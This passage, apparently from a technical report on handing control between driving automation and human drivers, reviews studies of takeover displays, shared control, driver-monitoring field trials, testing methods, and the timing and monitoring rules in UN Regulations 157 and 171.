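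A useful standard for each case is what the driver would have done with all the information the car had. Waymo's driver probably would not have steered right if they had known about the motorcycle, so a signal that discouraged the swerve would have helped. A driver who knew that the automation had a 30% chance of failing at the roadworks would have taken over, so software that gave no warning would have worked against them. Steering resistance is harder to justify by this standard, because a wheel that is equally stiff for everyone hinders a driver who has seen a real hazard as much as one who is about to cause a crash.

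## Which designs help drivers take over at the right time?

A helpful design has to treat necessary and unnecessary takeovers differently, which a stiff steering wheel does not. It can do so by giving drivers better information, more time, or support once they have begun to steer. Researchers have tried all of these, but many measured how aware or trusting drivers felt rather than how well they took over. Feng warns that drivers can rate takeover information more highly without becoming more aware of the situation.

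### Showing what the car has detected

Even in a silent failure, a car's display might reveal that the automation has missed something. Wang, He and colleagues tested this in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) with 48 drivers in a moving simulator of a Level 2 car. One display drew coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another drew the car's planned path as a green line on the road, and a third combined the two. A quarter of the drivers had no such display. Each driver met six silent failures, in which a hazard appeared, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and no alarm sounded. The displays showed no box around the hazard, or showed the green line running straight through it.

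The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, where the average rating was 5.2. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points and the combined display by about 21, where the average was 46. But the type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in 186 of 218 recorded failures. Daylight and a clearly visible hazard made much more difference. Many things besides the display also influence drivers' awareness. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 studies, lists 23 factors.

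Drivers who could see the automation's plans did not respond significantly better when it failed, yet just afterwards they reported trusting it more than other drivers did. This is worrying because a driver who becomes more trusting in this way has lowered their estimate of q, the chance of failure, without any better reason to do so.

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by raising awareness, which was associated with successful takeovers. For the boxes, the estimated indirect effect was 0.43 and the direct effect was close to zero. For the planned path, an indirect gain of 0.33 came with a direct loss of 0.34. The loss was not statistically significant, but at face value the two roughly cancel out. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably remember having been alert. The researchers acknowledge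 that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. They also cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved responses to silent failures, so the evidence on planned paths is mixed.

The experiment can't show whether the boxes would work for someone who owns the car. Its participants had practised with a silent failure and then experienced six more in a single drive, so they had good reason to look for missing boxes. An owner might see correct boxes for months before needing to notice a missing one.

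### Uncertainty displays and early warnings

A car could also display how confident its software is. *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 96 interfaces, most of them tested in simulators or laboratories. It reports that telling drivers the automation's level of confidence, the reason for a request and the consequences of ignoring it improved their awareness and made them more likely to comply with the car's prompts. The review groups these kinds of information together, so it is hard to tell how much the confidence display contributed.

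Such a display can help only if the software detects in time that it can't handle the situation. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford detected the Hyundai with low confidence, and too late for any display to help.

Early requests to monitor have better evidence behind them. The car first asks the driver to watch the road, then later asks them to take over. In the experiments that Mehrotra and colleagues cite, these early alerts led drivers to look at the road more, put their other task aside before the handoff, and take over better. In another experiment, people drove better with messages that conveyed timing, such as "takeover soon" and "takeover now", than with less urgent wording.

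The method works only when the car can foresee the problem, as it can with roadworks on a map, so it doesn't help in a silent failure. It might also become less effective if most of the requests prove unnecessary, so choosing how early and how often to ask is much the same problem as setting an adaptive time budget.

### Cues through the skin

A driver absorbed in a film or a game is already using their eyes and ears, but the car can still inform them through touch. In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis (Pandey, 2021), participants played the game Fruit Ninja in a driving simulator while Level 4 automation drove. Some participants felt vibration patterns that represented different road and traffic situations. This group answered more questions about the road correctly than participants without the vibrations, looked up less often, and did about as well at the game.

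Looking up less often is a good result if the aim is to keep people informed while they play, but it is more worrying if they may have to drive, because a buzz that means "oncoming traffic" doesn't show them where there is room to steer. Pandey measured awareness, glances, game scores and satisfaction, so the thesis doesn't show whether the cues would help anyone take over.

Mehrotra and colleagues cite experiments in which cues that point to things around the car led to faster responses, quicker lane changes and more glances at the rear-view mirror. However, the large meta-analysis of takeover times found that signals pointing towards a hazard did not shorten those times on average, so any benefit may be more in what drivers do when they take over than in how soon they start.

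Drivers can also respond to a helpful cue by taking more risks. Pandey describes research by Melman and colleagues on steering wheels that use force to help drivers keep their lane. The help may have encouraged drivers to speed, and the researchers had to consider changing the feedback to prevent this.

### Conversation and explanation

*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the test-track study of conversation that Feng cites. Forty people each spent about 50 minutes in a Level 3 prototype vehicle going round a closed circuit. Near the end, 25 of them talked for two minutes with a voice agent based on GPT-4, which asked how alert they felt and what they could see around them. The other 15 had no conversation. The researchers conclude from sleepiness ratings, video and interviews that the agent helped people stay alert.

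One two-minute conversation can't show whether the effect would last once drivers got used to the agent. A driver who at first enjoys being asked about roadside wildlife may be tired of it after several commutes. The researchers also note that rating their sleepiness aloud can wake participants up a little, although both groups had to do it.

The only figure on takeovers comes from earlier work by Mahajan and colleagues, which Cockram and colleagues summarise. The researchers played recorded messages every three minutes during a 30-minute simulated Level 3 drive, and people who heard them were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully. If that is a relative increase, the success rate could have risen from 50% to about 70%, for example, or from 70% to about 97%. The messages included hazard alerts as well as small talk, so the small talk may not explain the whole improvement.

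Conversation during the handoff, however, uses up the time budget. If a question and its answer take four seconds of a seven-second budget, the remaining three are barely enough for an average driver to touch the controls. Feng argues that the car should ask a question only if the answer will improve its decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes. The car also has to keep driving safely while it waits, and it needs a plan in case the answer is unclear or never comes.

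A short explanation takes less time than a dialogue. Mehrotra and colleagues report that drivers generally prefer a takeover request that gives its reason, and that information about urgency or the surroundings has shortened reaction times in some experiments. Drivers' preference is weak evidence on its own that explanations help, since a plausible explanation can be wrong. In one experiment they reviewed, misleading alerts slowed drivers' responses and their search for hazards.

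### Handing over gradually

These designs all try to prepare the driver before the takeover, while shared control keeps the automation involved after the driver has begun to take over. The steering games described earlier calculate how much the driver and the automation should each contribute. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) used a simple blend that gave each half the control.

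Thirty-two drivers, aged 22 to 34, tried shared control and a full takeover in a simulator with a gaming wheel and pedals. The car followed another vehicle, which suddenly braked as hard as it could. In the ordinary scenario, the vehicle braked one second after the takeover request, and in the urgent scenario, it braked at the same moment as the request. Every driver tried both scenarios with each type of control.

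The main measure was the minimum time to collision during each takeover. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. The minimum was significantly larger with shared control in both scenarios, so drivers on the whole kept a better margin. Two other measures, how long and how far time to collision fell below a threshold, did not improve significantly. Drivers tended to brake later with shared control, perhaps because they could feel the car already slowing.

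In the urgent scenario, shared control widened the differences between drivers, and several of them crashed while using it. Zhou and colleagues link the poor results to mental workload:

| Change in minimum time to collision with shared control, urgent scenario | Drivers | Average change in reported workload |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.2 s better | 26 | +0.2 |
| Within 0.2 s | 5 | +6.1 |
| More than 0.2 s worse | 1 | +18.7 |

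The pattern fits the explanation, but the bottom row has data from only one driver. The pattern also suggests that shared control didn't cause most of the crashes. If several drivers crashed with shared control and only one did clearly worse with it than without it, the others must have crashed, or come very close, in the full takeover too.

A bigger limitation is that the automation's half of the control was a recording of an experienced driver on the same route. The takeover request in the ordinary scenario stood for something like a sensor failure, but such a failure couldn't affect the recording. In a real car, it might affect the half of the control that the automation keeps. The experiment therefore supports gradual handoffs when the automation can still drive competently, such as on the approach to a mapped limit, but provides little evidence about sudden faults. Shehmar and colleagues'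 newer adaptive scheme has not yet been tested with live drivers.

### Drivers learn what satisfies the monitor

Few of these experiments lasted long enough to show how people change with practice. Two field studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did, because they lent people cars for four weeks.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. The drivers used 2020 Tesla Model 3s and covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot, which at the time measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If it sensed too little force, it flashed a blue light and displayed an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, usually within 15 seconds, it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

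| Week | Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Over the month, escalated reminders became 64% less frequent, while reminders that ended at the first stage became 26% more frequent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before it escalated. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Drivers put a hand back on the wheel about as quickly as before, but by the fourth week they took it off again about a second sooner.

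The escalating warnings changed drivers' behaviour by teaching them to respond before the sounds began, but this falls short of teaching them to supervise the automation. Lockouts became rarer, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to a new car. The researchers also analysed only the video around reminders, so drivers' attention during the rest of each trip is unknown.

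The monitor also made mistakes. In about half of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't pushing hard enough for the sensor to detect it. Drivers stopped a reminder with a knee or another part of the body 126 times. The reminder itself distracted drivers for a few seconds. It appeared on the car's central screen, and the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77% just before it to 56% while it was showing.

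A simple calculation shows why quick responses are a poor goal for a monitor. Suppose the car waits T seconds before it issues a reminder, the driver takes r seconds to respond, and then holds the wheel for h seconds before letting go again. The share of time with hands off is

(T + r) / (T + r + h).

As an illustration, suppose a system reminds the driver after 30 seconds with hands off the wheel, and the driver responds in 3 seconds and holds on for 2 before letting go again. The driver's hands are then off the wheel 94% of the time, and responding in one second instead of three leaves that share at about 94%. Reminding the driver after 10 seconds lowers it to 87%, and also requiring the driver to hold on for 10 seconds lowers it to 57%. BlueCruise's gaze rule had the same weakness, because a brief glance could reset it. Mueller and colleagues suggest, as ideas to test, earlier reminders,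 faster escalation, and a system that keeps count of its reminders during a trip.

The other field study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 people driving Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, which also monitored force on the wheel. The table shows what share of their driving time on motorways and similar roads they spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating.

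| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction then more than tripled. A two-week test would have shown only the decrease. However, these groups used Pilot Assist for only 1.0 and 0.6 hours in the second half of the month, so their later figures are based on very little driving.

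Group C drove after a software update gave the hands-on-wheel warnings stronger colours and sounds, but it was the most distracted of the three groups. This doesn't show that the new warnings increased distraction, because Group C also drove more and its training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. The warnings also responded only to missing steering force, so a driver holding the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other might not trigger them.

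Cameras that track gaze address part of this problem, although the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes show how they can fail too. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) found that many systems did not adequately check whether drivers were looking at the road or ready to take control, and that many gave reminders too late or too weakly. The later discussion of rules covers monitoring required by law.

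### Four design principles

Cars should inform drivers of the limits that apply in the present situation. The most direct support comes from experiments in which early requests to monitor improved takeovers. Boxes around detected objects improved awareness but did not significantly improve takeovers overall. Only about 2% of the interfaces that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed told drivers what a sensor failure would mean and what to do about it. Some limits are easy to announce. BlueCruise's limit on reacting to stationary vehicles applied above 65 mph, so the car could have warned the San Antonio driver about it based on speed alone, without detecting the Honda. It is untested whether he would have acted on such a message or stopped noticing it after a week.

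Automation should be easy to override, and the override should have a predictable effect. Mehrotra and colleagues report that letting drivers override a Level 3 car's decisions worked well in experiments. In the IIHS survey, owners whose cars kept helping while they steered were more willing to step in, but the survey recorded only what they said they would do. In the game-theoretic models, a driver with an unreliable override should rationally wait longer before trying it. But an override can be too easy to trigger, since NHTSA found dozens of crashes after drivers had apparently switched off Autopilot's steering by accident. A clear signal of what has just switched off might reduce that danger without making the wheel harder to turn, though this too is based on argument rather than data.

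All cars should follow the same rule for whether the driver or the automation is driving after each kind of input. There is good evidence that drivers need this, since owners often misunderstand their own car's rule and people who switch between Level 2 and Level 3 make more mode errors. The benefit of a common rule is supported only by argument, because these studies didn't compare drivers who had one with drivers who had today's mix of rules.

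The car also needs a safe fallback for when no one responds. Four of the 14 Tesla drivers ignored reminders long enough to trigger a lockout at least once, within a month of first using the system and while researchers were filming them. IIHS gives a good safeguard rating only to systems that have an appropriate emergency procedure for drivers who don't respond to alerts. This is a recommendation, and the field studies don't show which procedure is safest. Slowing down in the lane reduces the force of a crash with something ahead but can leave the car as an obstacle for others. Moving to the hard shoulder first seems better where there is one, but it is the most demanding option for the automation at a time when it may be least able to drive.

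## How can the effect on drivers be tested before and after release?

Testers have to measure what the driver believes about the automation, what the driver does, and whether the takeover succeeds separately, because any of these can change without the others. A reminder that gets hands back on the wheel, or a display that drivers like, may not improve the next takeover. In the experiments described earlier, a display raised trust without significantly improving takeovers, and drivers whose car had left its lane still called the takeover successful.

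### What behaviour reveals about belief

Cameras and sensors can record what a driver does and how the takeover ends, but researchers have to infer what the driver believed. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) explains why that inference is weak. A driver using a hands-on Level 2 system replies to a text message from their spouse. The driver may think the car is in a mode that allows this, or may know that it isn't and decide that the spouse matters more. A camera would record the same behaviour either way. A clearer display might help the confused driver, but the driver who chose to reply anyway already knows the mode doesn't allow it.

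Correct behaviour is also ambiguous, because a driver who is wrong about which mode the car is in can still act correctly by luck or because the car's design nudges them into it. Plum and Shi draw these possibilities as a tree that branches first on whether the driver understands the mode and then on whether the behaviour suits it. On two of the four paths, the driver either understands the mode but acts wrongly or misunderstands it but acts correctly.

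Suppose 80 of 100 drivers know which mode is on, and 8 of them text anyway. The other 20 are confused about the mode, and 12 of them text. A tester who counts every texting driver as confused gets the right total, 20, but wrongly includes 8 who know the mode and misses 8 confused drivers who don't text. The carmaker then adds an alarm that sounds when a driver picks up a phone. It stops 9 of the confused drivers from texting and no one else. The number of drivers texting falls from 20 to 11, but 20 drivers are still confused.

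Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures of mode awareness, because a result from any one of them can have more than one explanation. A slow response when the mode changes, for example, may come from confusion, tiredness or inattention. They know of no standard way to measure mode awareness, and they report no experiment.

The most direct method is to ask drivers during the drive. De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Who is driving?*, a study for the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. They searched the manuals and owners' forums of two production cars for features that might confuse people, and built mock-ups of them in a virtual-reality simulator. The simulator paused mid-drive while the researchers asked participants which mode they thought was on. Testers can check the answers against the actual mode, but the pause interrupts the drive and may make people pay more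 attention to the mode afterwards.

Questionnaires about displays are easier to use, but they measure how clear a display seems to drivers. *Automated Driving System HMIs* (2024) presents nine statements about whether a car's human-machine interface (HMI) gives clear and unambiguous information, which drivers rate on a seven-point scale. In a test with 23 people who watched film clips, the ratings reliably separated clear designs from unclear ones. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, used the questionnaire in a driving simulator and added designs of intermediate quality. The ratings can help designers compare displays, but a display can seem clear to a driver who has misunderstood it, as the IIHS survey of owners suggests.

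### TNO's method for finding confusions

Van der Ploeg and colleagues at TNO developed a way to look for possible driver confusion before it happens. They started from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed. A camera that can't pick out a grey object in fog, for instance, has a design weakness but no broken part. They reasoned that this standard fits better than ISO 26262, which deals with faults in the electronics, because a display can confuse a driver without any fault.

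An assessor using their method goes through six steps:

1. List the car's automation modes and all the ways in which the car and driver communicate.
2. List the conditions that each mode needs, using the owner's manual.
3. Draw a diagram of how the car moves from one mode to another.
4. For each change of mode, draw the messages and inputs that pass between the automation, the display and the driver, including what the driver has to notice, understand and decide.
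5. Ask how each message or input could go wrong. The sender might not transmit it, or the receiver might miss it, misread it or get it late.
6. Define a measurable test for each possible problem, and try it on the car.

The fifth step applies in both directions, since a driver can misread a warning and a car can fail to respond to a pedal. The researchers designed the method for a vehicle approval authority, which has the finished car and its manual but may not have the design documents. They first tried it on paper with a Mercedes EQS, then on the road with the BMW 740d.

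The second step alone shows why a takeover request can puzzle a driver. BMW's manual lists more than 30 conditions for the Level 3 mode, including a dry road, phone reception, enough washer fluid for the sensors and a driver who isn't wearing gloves. If one of these conditions is no longer met, the driver may see nothing on the road to explain the request.

The researchers listed their planned tests in a matrix of 38 numbered rows. Each row had space for a starting mode, the expected final mode, the action to try, any variations, a pass or fail mark, the time and comments. One row tested whether the accelerator would switch off Level 3, and the failure described earlier is called "not ideal" in that row's comments. The researchers carried out the full analysis for only two mode changes, from hands-on to hands-free Level 2 driving and from Level 3 to manual driving.

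In their analysis of the accelerator incident, the researchers break the takeover into separate exchanges and identify two that failed. The driver thought the takeover request meant he should speed up, and the car then registered the pedal but did not treat it as a takeover. The two failures may need different remedies, and for the second the researchers suggest a sound telling the driver to grip the wheel. The car was following the international rules, so a compliance check would not have found the problem. Other drivers responded well to requests when they had no urgent need for a pedal.

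Driving the car also exposed mistakes in the analysis done on paper. The researchers had misunderstood the switch to hands-free driving from the manual and had to redraw their diagram of it. The manual also said that green lights on the wheel would come on when the Level 2 modes were active, but they never did, even with the option enabled.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not estimate how often a confusion would cause harm, so the method can't rank the problems it finds. It covers changes of mode and may miss confusion that arises within a mode. It assumes that drivers have read the manual and have no habits from other cars. Assessors who know the car well may also miss what would confuse a newcomer.

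The researchers also cannot tell whether their list of triggering situations is complete. Ordinary traffic, rather than a planned test, triggered the accelerator incident. The researchers suggest that an authority could ask the manufacturer for "irrefutable proof" that the listed confusions do not occur, but no finite number of trials can provide such proof.

### Feeling in control and being in control

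*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* used a simulator experiment to test how well drivers' own sense of control matches what they do. A close match could let testers use that sense as a shortcut. Meaningful human control is the principle that automation should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that a person should remain responsible for what it does.

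Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel with force feedback. They could steer the simulated car but not change its speed, which was fixed at 50 km/h. The car travelled on a two-way rural road and had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached. Each person drove once manually and eight times with automation, four with shared control and four with traded control. In every automated run, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist it was meant to avoid. After each run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10.

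With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations sooner. They also kept a larger minimum time to collision (by 0.35 standard deviations) and used less peak steering force (by 0.57). The difference in reaction time is uncertain because the researchers defined the driver's first response differently for the two types of control. The difference in time to collision doesn't have this problem.

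Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest complacency could explain this, but drivers also tended to feel more in control with shared control, where they reacted sooner. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in control.

Chance is a third possible explanation. The researchers tested 15 links between ratings and behaviour, and this one had a p-value of 0.014. If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.986¹⁵) of at least one result this strong. In the other significant link, drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation steered against each other more. Its p-value was 0.001, so it is harder to attribute to chance. The automation was following a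 recorded path and could not adapt to them, so careful tuning of steering forces might make drivers feel understood by a car that has no model of them.

The researchers present their results as preliminary evidence for a testing method. The participants were mostly students and academics, had practised with both types of control, and had heard that the automation might cause collisions. Even so, the experiment does not support using a high rating of control instead of measuring the response to a failure.

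### Testing software that adapts to the driver

A fixed chime is the same for every driver, but adaptive software varies when it prompts and which drivers it prompts, so records of its prompts can be misleading. Suppose a car meets 1,000 easy situations, in which 95% of takeovers succeed, and 1,000 hard ones, in which 70% succeed. Prompts don't change either rate, but the software prompts the driver in 800 of the easy situations and only 200 of the hard ones. Takeovers would then succeed 90% of the time with a prompt and 75% without one, because most of the prompted situations were easy.

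| | Easy situations | Hard situations | Successful takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a prompt | 800 | 200 | 90% |
| Without a prompt | 200 | 800 | 75% |

The prompts seem to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, although they have no effect. Feng proposes that researchers using simulators choose the content and timing of messages at random, which breaks the link between prompts and easy situations. Feng also proposes recording the policy that selected each action, including any decision not to send a message. An analyst could then compare prompted and unprompted takeovers separately within easy and hard situations.

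Feng also wants researchers to test driver models on interaction policies that were not in the training data. Researchers often train a model on some drivers and test it on others, but all of those drivers may have had the same warnings. A model that predicts how drivers respond to a chime may fail when the car asks them a question and waits for an answer. The software in the earlier example, which had only given short time budgets, has the same problem.

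The last proposal is for long-term studies in which both the car and the driver change. An update might let a car steer around roadworks where it used to hand over control, or remove an ability that drivers had come to expect. Feng suggests tracking whether drivers notice the new limits, and comparing software that stores memories of a driver for a long time with software that stores only recent trips or nothing. Researchers would also need to log each version of the driving software, the driver model and the stored memories so that they could tell which change had made takeovers worse. Feng reports no data set or trial that carries out these proposals.

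### Holding the risk fixed

None of these methods directly tests whether automation that shapes drivers' beliefs makes those beliefs more accurate. Testers could check this by holding the risk on the road fixed, changing only the message or the driving style, and measuring whether drivers' beliefs and takeovers move towards or away from what the true risk calls for. The test is this report's inference from the work above, not a published procedure.

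For example, a simulated car could approach roadworks that its automation fails to handle in a known share of runs. Half the drivers, chosen at random, see "Roadworks detected", and the others see "Roadworks detected, no action needed". In some runs, the tester pauses the simulator and asks the driver how likely the automation is to fail. In the rest, the tester lets the car continue and records whether the driver takes over. The tester doesn't ask the question in these runs because it could prompt a takeover.

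The table extends the earlier example of a roadworks display, with its 20% threshold for taking over. All the numbers are illustrative.

| True chance of failure | Drivers' average estimate, plain message | Estimate, reassuring message | Takeovers, plain message | Takeovers, reassuring message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

The reassuring message affects drivers the same way in both rows, but it helps them when the true risk is 5% and harms them when it is 30%. A test therefore needs at least one risk below the threshold and one above it. An experiment with automation that never fails, such as Jeevanandam and Jain's, can reveal needless takeovers but not whether a design makes drivers less likely to take over when they need to.

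To test how the car's driving style affects when drivers take over, the researchers could make it brake early and smoothly for some drivers and late for others, while keeping the chance of failure at the roadworks the same. If the software chooses its own messages, they should also group the runs by what it had detected, to check whether it withheld information from drivers, as in the persuasion example.

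*Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025) is a partial precedent, since it changed the wording but not the systems described. The study showed 37 people videos of displays for seven driving systems. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode", and short reminders of the driver's role. The other saw names such as "Premium Cruise" and no reminders. The first group answered 73% of questions about the driver's role correctly, and the second answered 50%. At the end, both groups were about equally sure of their answers, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

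Nobody drove in that experiment, and it can't separate the effects of the names and the reminders because both changed together. More than half of the first group said they had used the reminders to answer the questions. The fixed-risk test needs failure rates far higher than in a real car, because otherwise the testers would need an enormous number of runs. Drivers who see frequent failures will become wary, so the test can show the direction of an effect better than its size on the road.

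### How much a clean record proves

If each takeover fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, p, is about 1%. In a fleet that issued 10,000 takeover requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failed takeovers daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such trials.

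Repeated trials with the same people are not independent. If 30 drivers each complete ten takeovers without a failure, the 300 successes come from only 30 people, and the share of drivers who would struggle could still be as high as 9.5%. BMW's engineers timed the reactions of 18 drivers in Phoenix. All 18 steered back, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15% among similar drivers in the same test. These estimates apply only to situations like those tested, so 300 successful takeovers on dry afternoons provide little evidence about how drivers would perform on a wet night.

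Comparing two designs also requires a large sample. Suppose drivers take over in 90% of the cases where they need to, and a reassuring display lowers that to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 200 drivers for each display. An experiment with 24 drivers would probably not detect the difference.

### Simulators, hidden drivers and fleets

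No single setting can provide all of this evidence.

| Setting | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The effect of one message or failure at a known risk | Behaviour when a crash could hurt, or after months of use |
| Car with a hidden human driver | How people use a mode in real traffic before the automation exists | Responses to the real automation's faults |
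| Fleet data | Rare events, habits and the effects of updates | What drivers believed, and often what caused a change |

Simulators are the safest place to stage silent failures and the easiest place to randomise messages. Van der Ploeg and colleagues consider simulator and road tests complementary, because a simulator can repeat a situation exactly, while real traffic produces unplanned situations.

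A car with a hidden driver lets researchers study a Level 3 mode in traffic before they have automation that can do the driving. In Gothenburg, Novakazi and colleagues watched people drive, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards. They traced many errors to ideas the drivers already had, which a log of steering and pedal inputs would not show. But drivers were not allowed to leave Level 3 by steering or braking, so the study could not test the overrides that real owners would try.

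Only a fleet has enough takeovers to reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 takeovers. After release, a carmaker could send a new display to a randomly chosen half of its cars first and compare the two halves, which would avoid the bias in the prompt example. It could not ethically withhold takeover requests at random, so it would have to compare only versions that earlier tests had found safe. A count of takeovers doesn't show which were needed, so the carmaker would also have to judge a sample of cases from the sensor data, including some in which the driver did nothing. A short question on the screen after the trip could give some evidence of what drivers had believed, although they would already know the outcome when they answered.

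## What do the rules require, and who answers for a bad handoff?

Tests can show whether a display misleads drivers, but a carmaker may have no legal duty to run them. In the EU and other places that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, a public authority must check a car's design and grant type approval before anyone can buy the car. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator steps in afterwards. Governments negotiate the UN regulations at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Regulation 157 covers conditional automation in motorway lanes, and Regulation 171 covers partial automation.

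### At least ten seconds at Level 3

Regulation 157 originally applied up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets these times:

| Event | Clause | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The car must treat the driver as unavailable | 6.1.3 | Unless two separate signs, such as blinking and a deliberate movement, have shown availability in the last 30 s |
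| A warning to an unavailable driver becomes a takeover request | 6.1.3 | After 15 s at the latest |
| The takeover request becomes more insistent | 5.4.3 | After 4 s at the latest |
| The minimal risk manoeuvre begins | 5.4.4 | No sooner than 10 s after the request |

The car has to keep driving during those ten seconds. If the problem is known in advance, as with roadworks on a map, clause 5.4.2 requires a request early enough for the car to stop before the roadworks even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit for the manoeuvre, so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the roadworks.

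Drivers have less protection when a problem is unexpected. The car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, and after a severe fault it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once. These times also don't help in a silent failure, because they all start from something the car has detected.

Regulation 157 also lets the car reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision (clause 6.3). This could prevent a swerve like the one that injured the motorcyclist in Mountain View. The car must record each time it reduces or suppresses an input, along with every takeover request and minimal risk manoeuvre (clause 8.2).

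### Eyes and hands at Level 2

The original text of *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) took effect in September 2024 and leaves the driver responsible throughout. Clause 5.5.4.2 requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and where the driver is looking, and limits how late its warnings can come when it is travelling above 10 km/h.

| Driver's behaviour | First request | Request with sound or vibration | Order to take control | Car starts to stop itself |
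|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 18 s |
| Hands off the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | None required | 25 s |
| Hands off, but watching the road | 10 s | 20 s | None required | 30 s |

At 120 km/h, a car travels 600 metres in 18 seconds. The first request to look at the road may come earlier than five seconds, but it may also come as late as BlueCruise's alerts did for the San Antonio driver. Under the clause, a driver can count as watching again after a glance of only 200 milliseconds, the length of that driver's shortest glance. However, clause 5.5.4.2.5.3 requires the carmaker to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road. It sets no number, so the approval authority must judge whether the carmaker's solution is good enough.

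The hands rule has a similar weakness but lacks the remedy. By the earlier formula for reminders, with a five-second limit, a driver who takes three seconds to respond and then holds the wheel for two could keep their hands off it 80% of the time. The car must lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip only after more than one full escalation, in which the car starts to stop itself (clause 5.5.4.2.8).

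Several clauses address mode confusion:

- The display must show whether the system is active or on stand-by, and drivers must be able to tell it apart from any Level 3 system in the same car (5.5.4.1).
- When the driver switches the system off, no other system may take over continuous steering or speed control by itself (5.5.2.2).
- The car must tell the driver about any limit it has reached or detects ahead (5.5.4.1.1).
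- If the car can't detect one of its declared limits, the carmaker has to justify why this is safe (5.3.5.4).
- Free information for drivers must cover the system's limits, and carmakers must not mislead customers about them (5.6).

A carmaker that followed the last rule would almost certainly have to disclose a limit like BlueCruise's inability to slow for some stationary vehicles when traveling above 65 mph. But according to the regulation's introduction, no authority can guarantee that drivers will read the information.

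The rules only partly standardise how drivers override the system. If the driver brakes harder than the system, its speed control ends until the driver reactivates it. Pressing the accelerator suspends speed control temporarily. Turning the wheel overrides the automated steering and must take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up five kilograms. This limits how much a stiff wheel can add to c, the burden of stepping in. But clause 5.5.3.4 does not settle whether automated steering should resume by itself after the driver steers, and Tesla and Ford differed on this in the IIHS survey. The introduction calls for a separate common standard on overriding and displays.

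### Hands off, and manoeuvres the car starts itself

The World Forum has been loosening these rules in stages. A first series of amendments, which permits hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres on motorways, became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no country objected, according to a United Nations notice (2025). A system-initiated manoeuvre is one the car begins without asking the driver to confirm it, such as overtaking a lorry.

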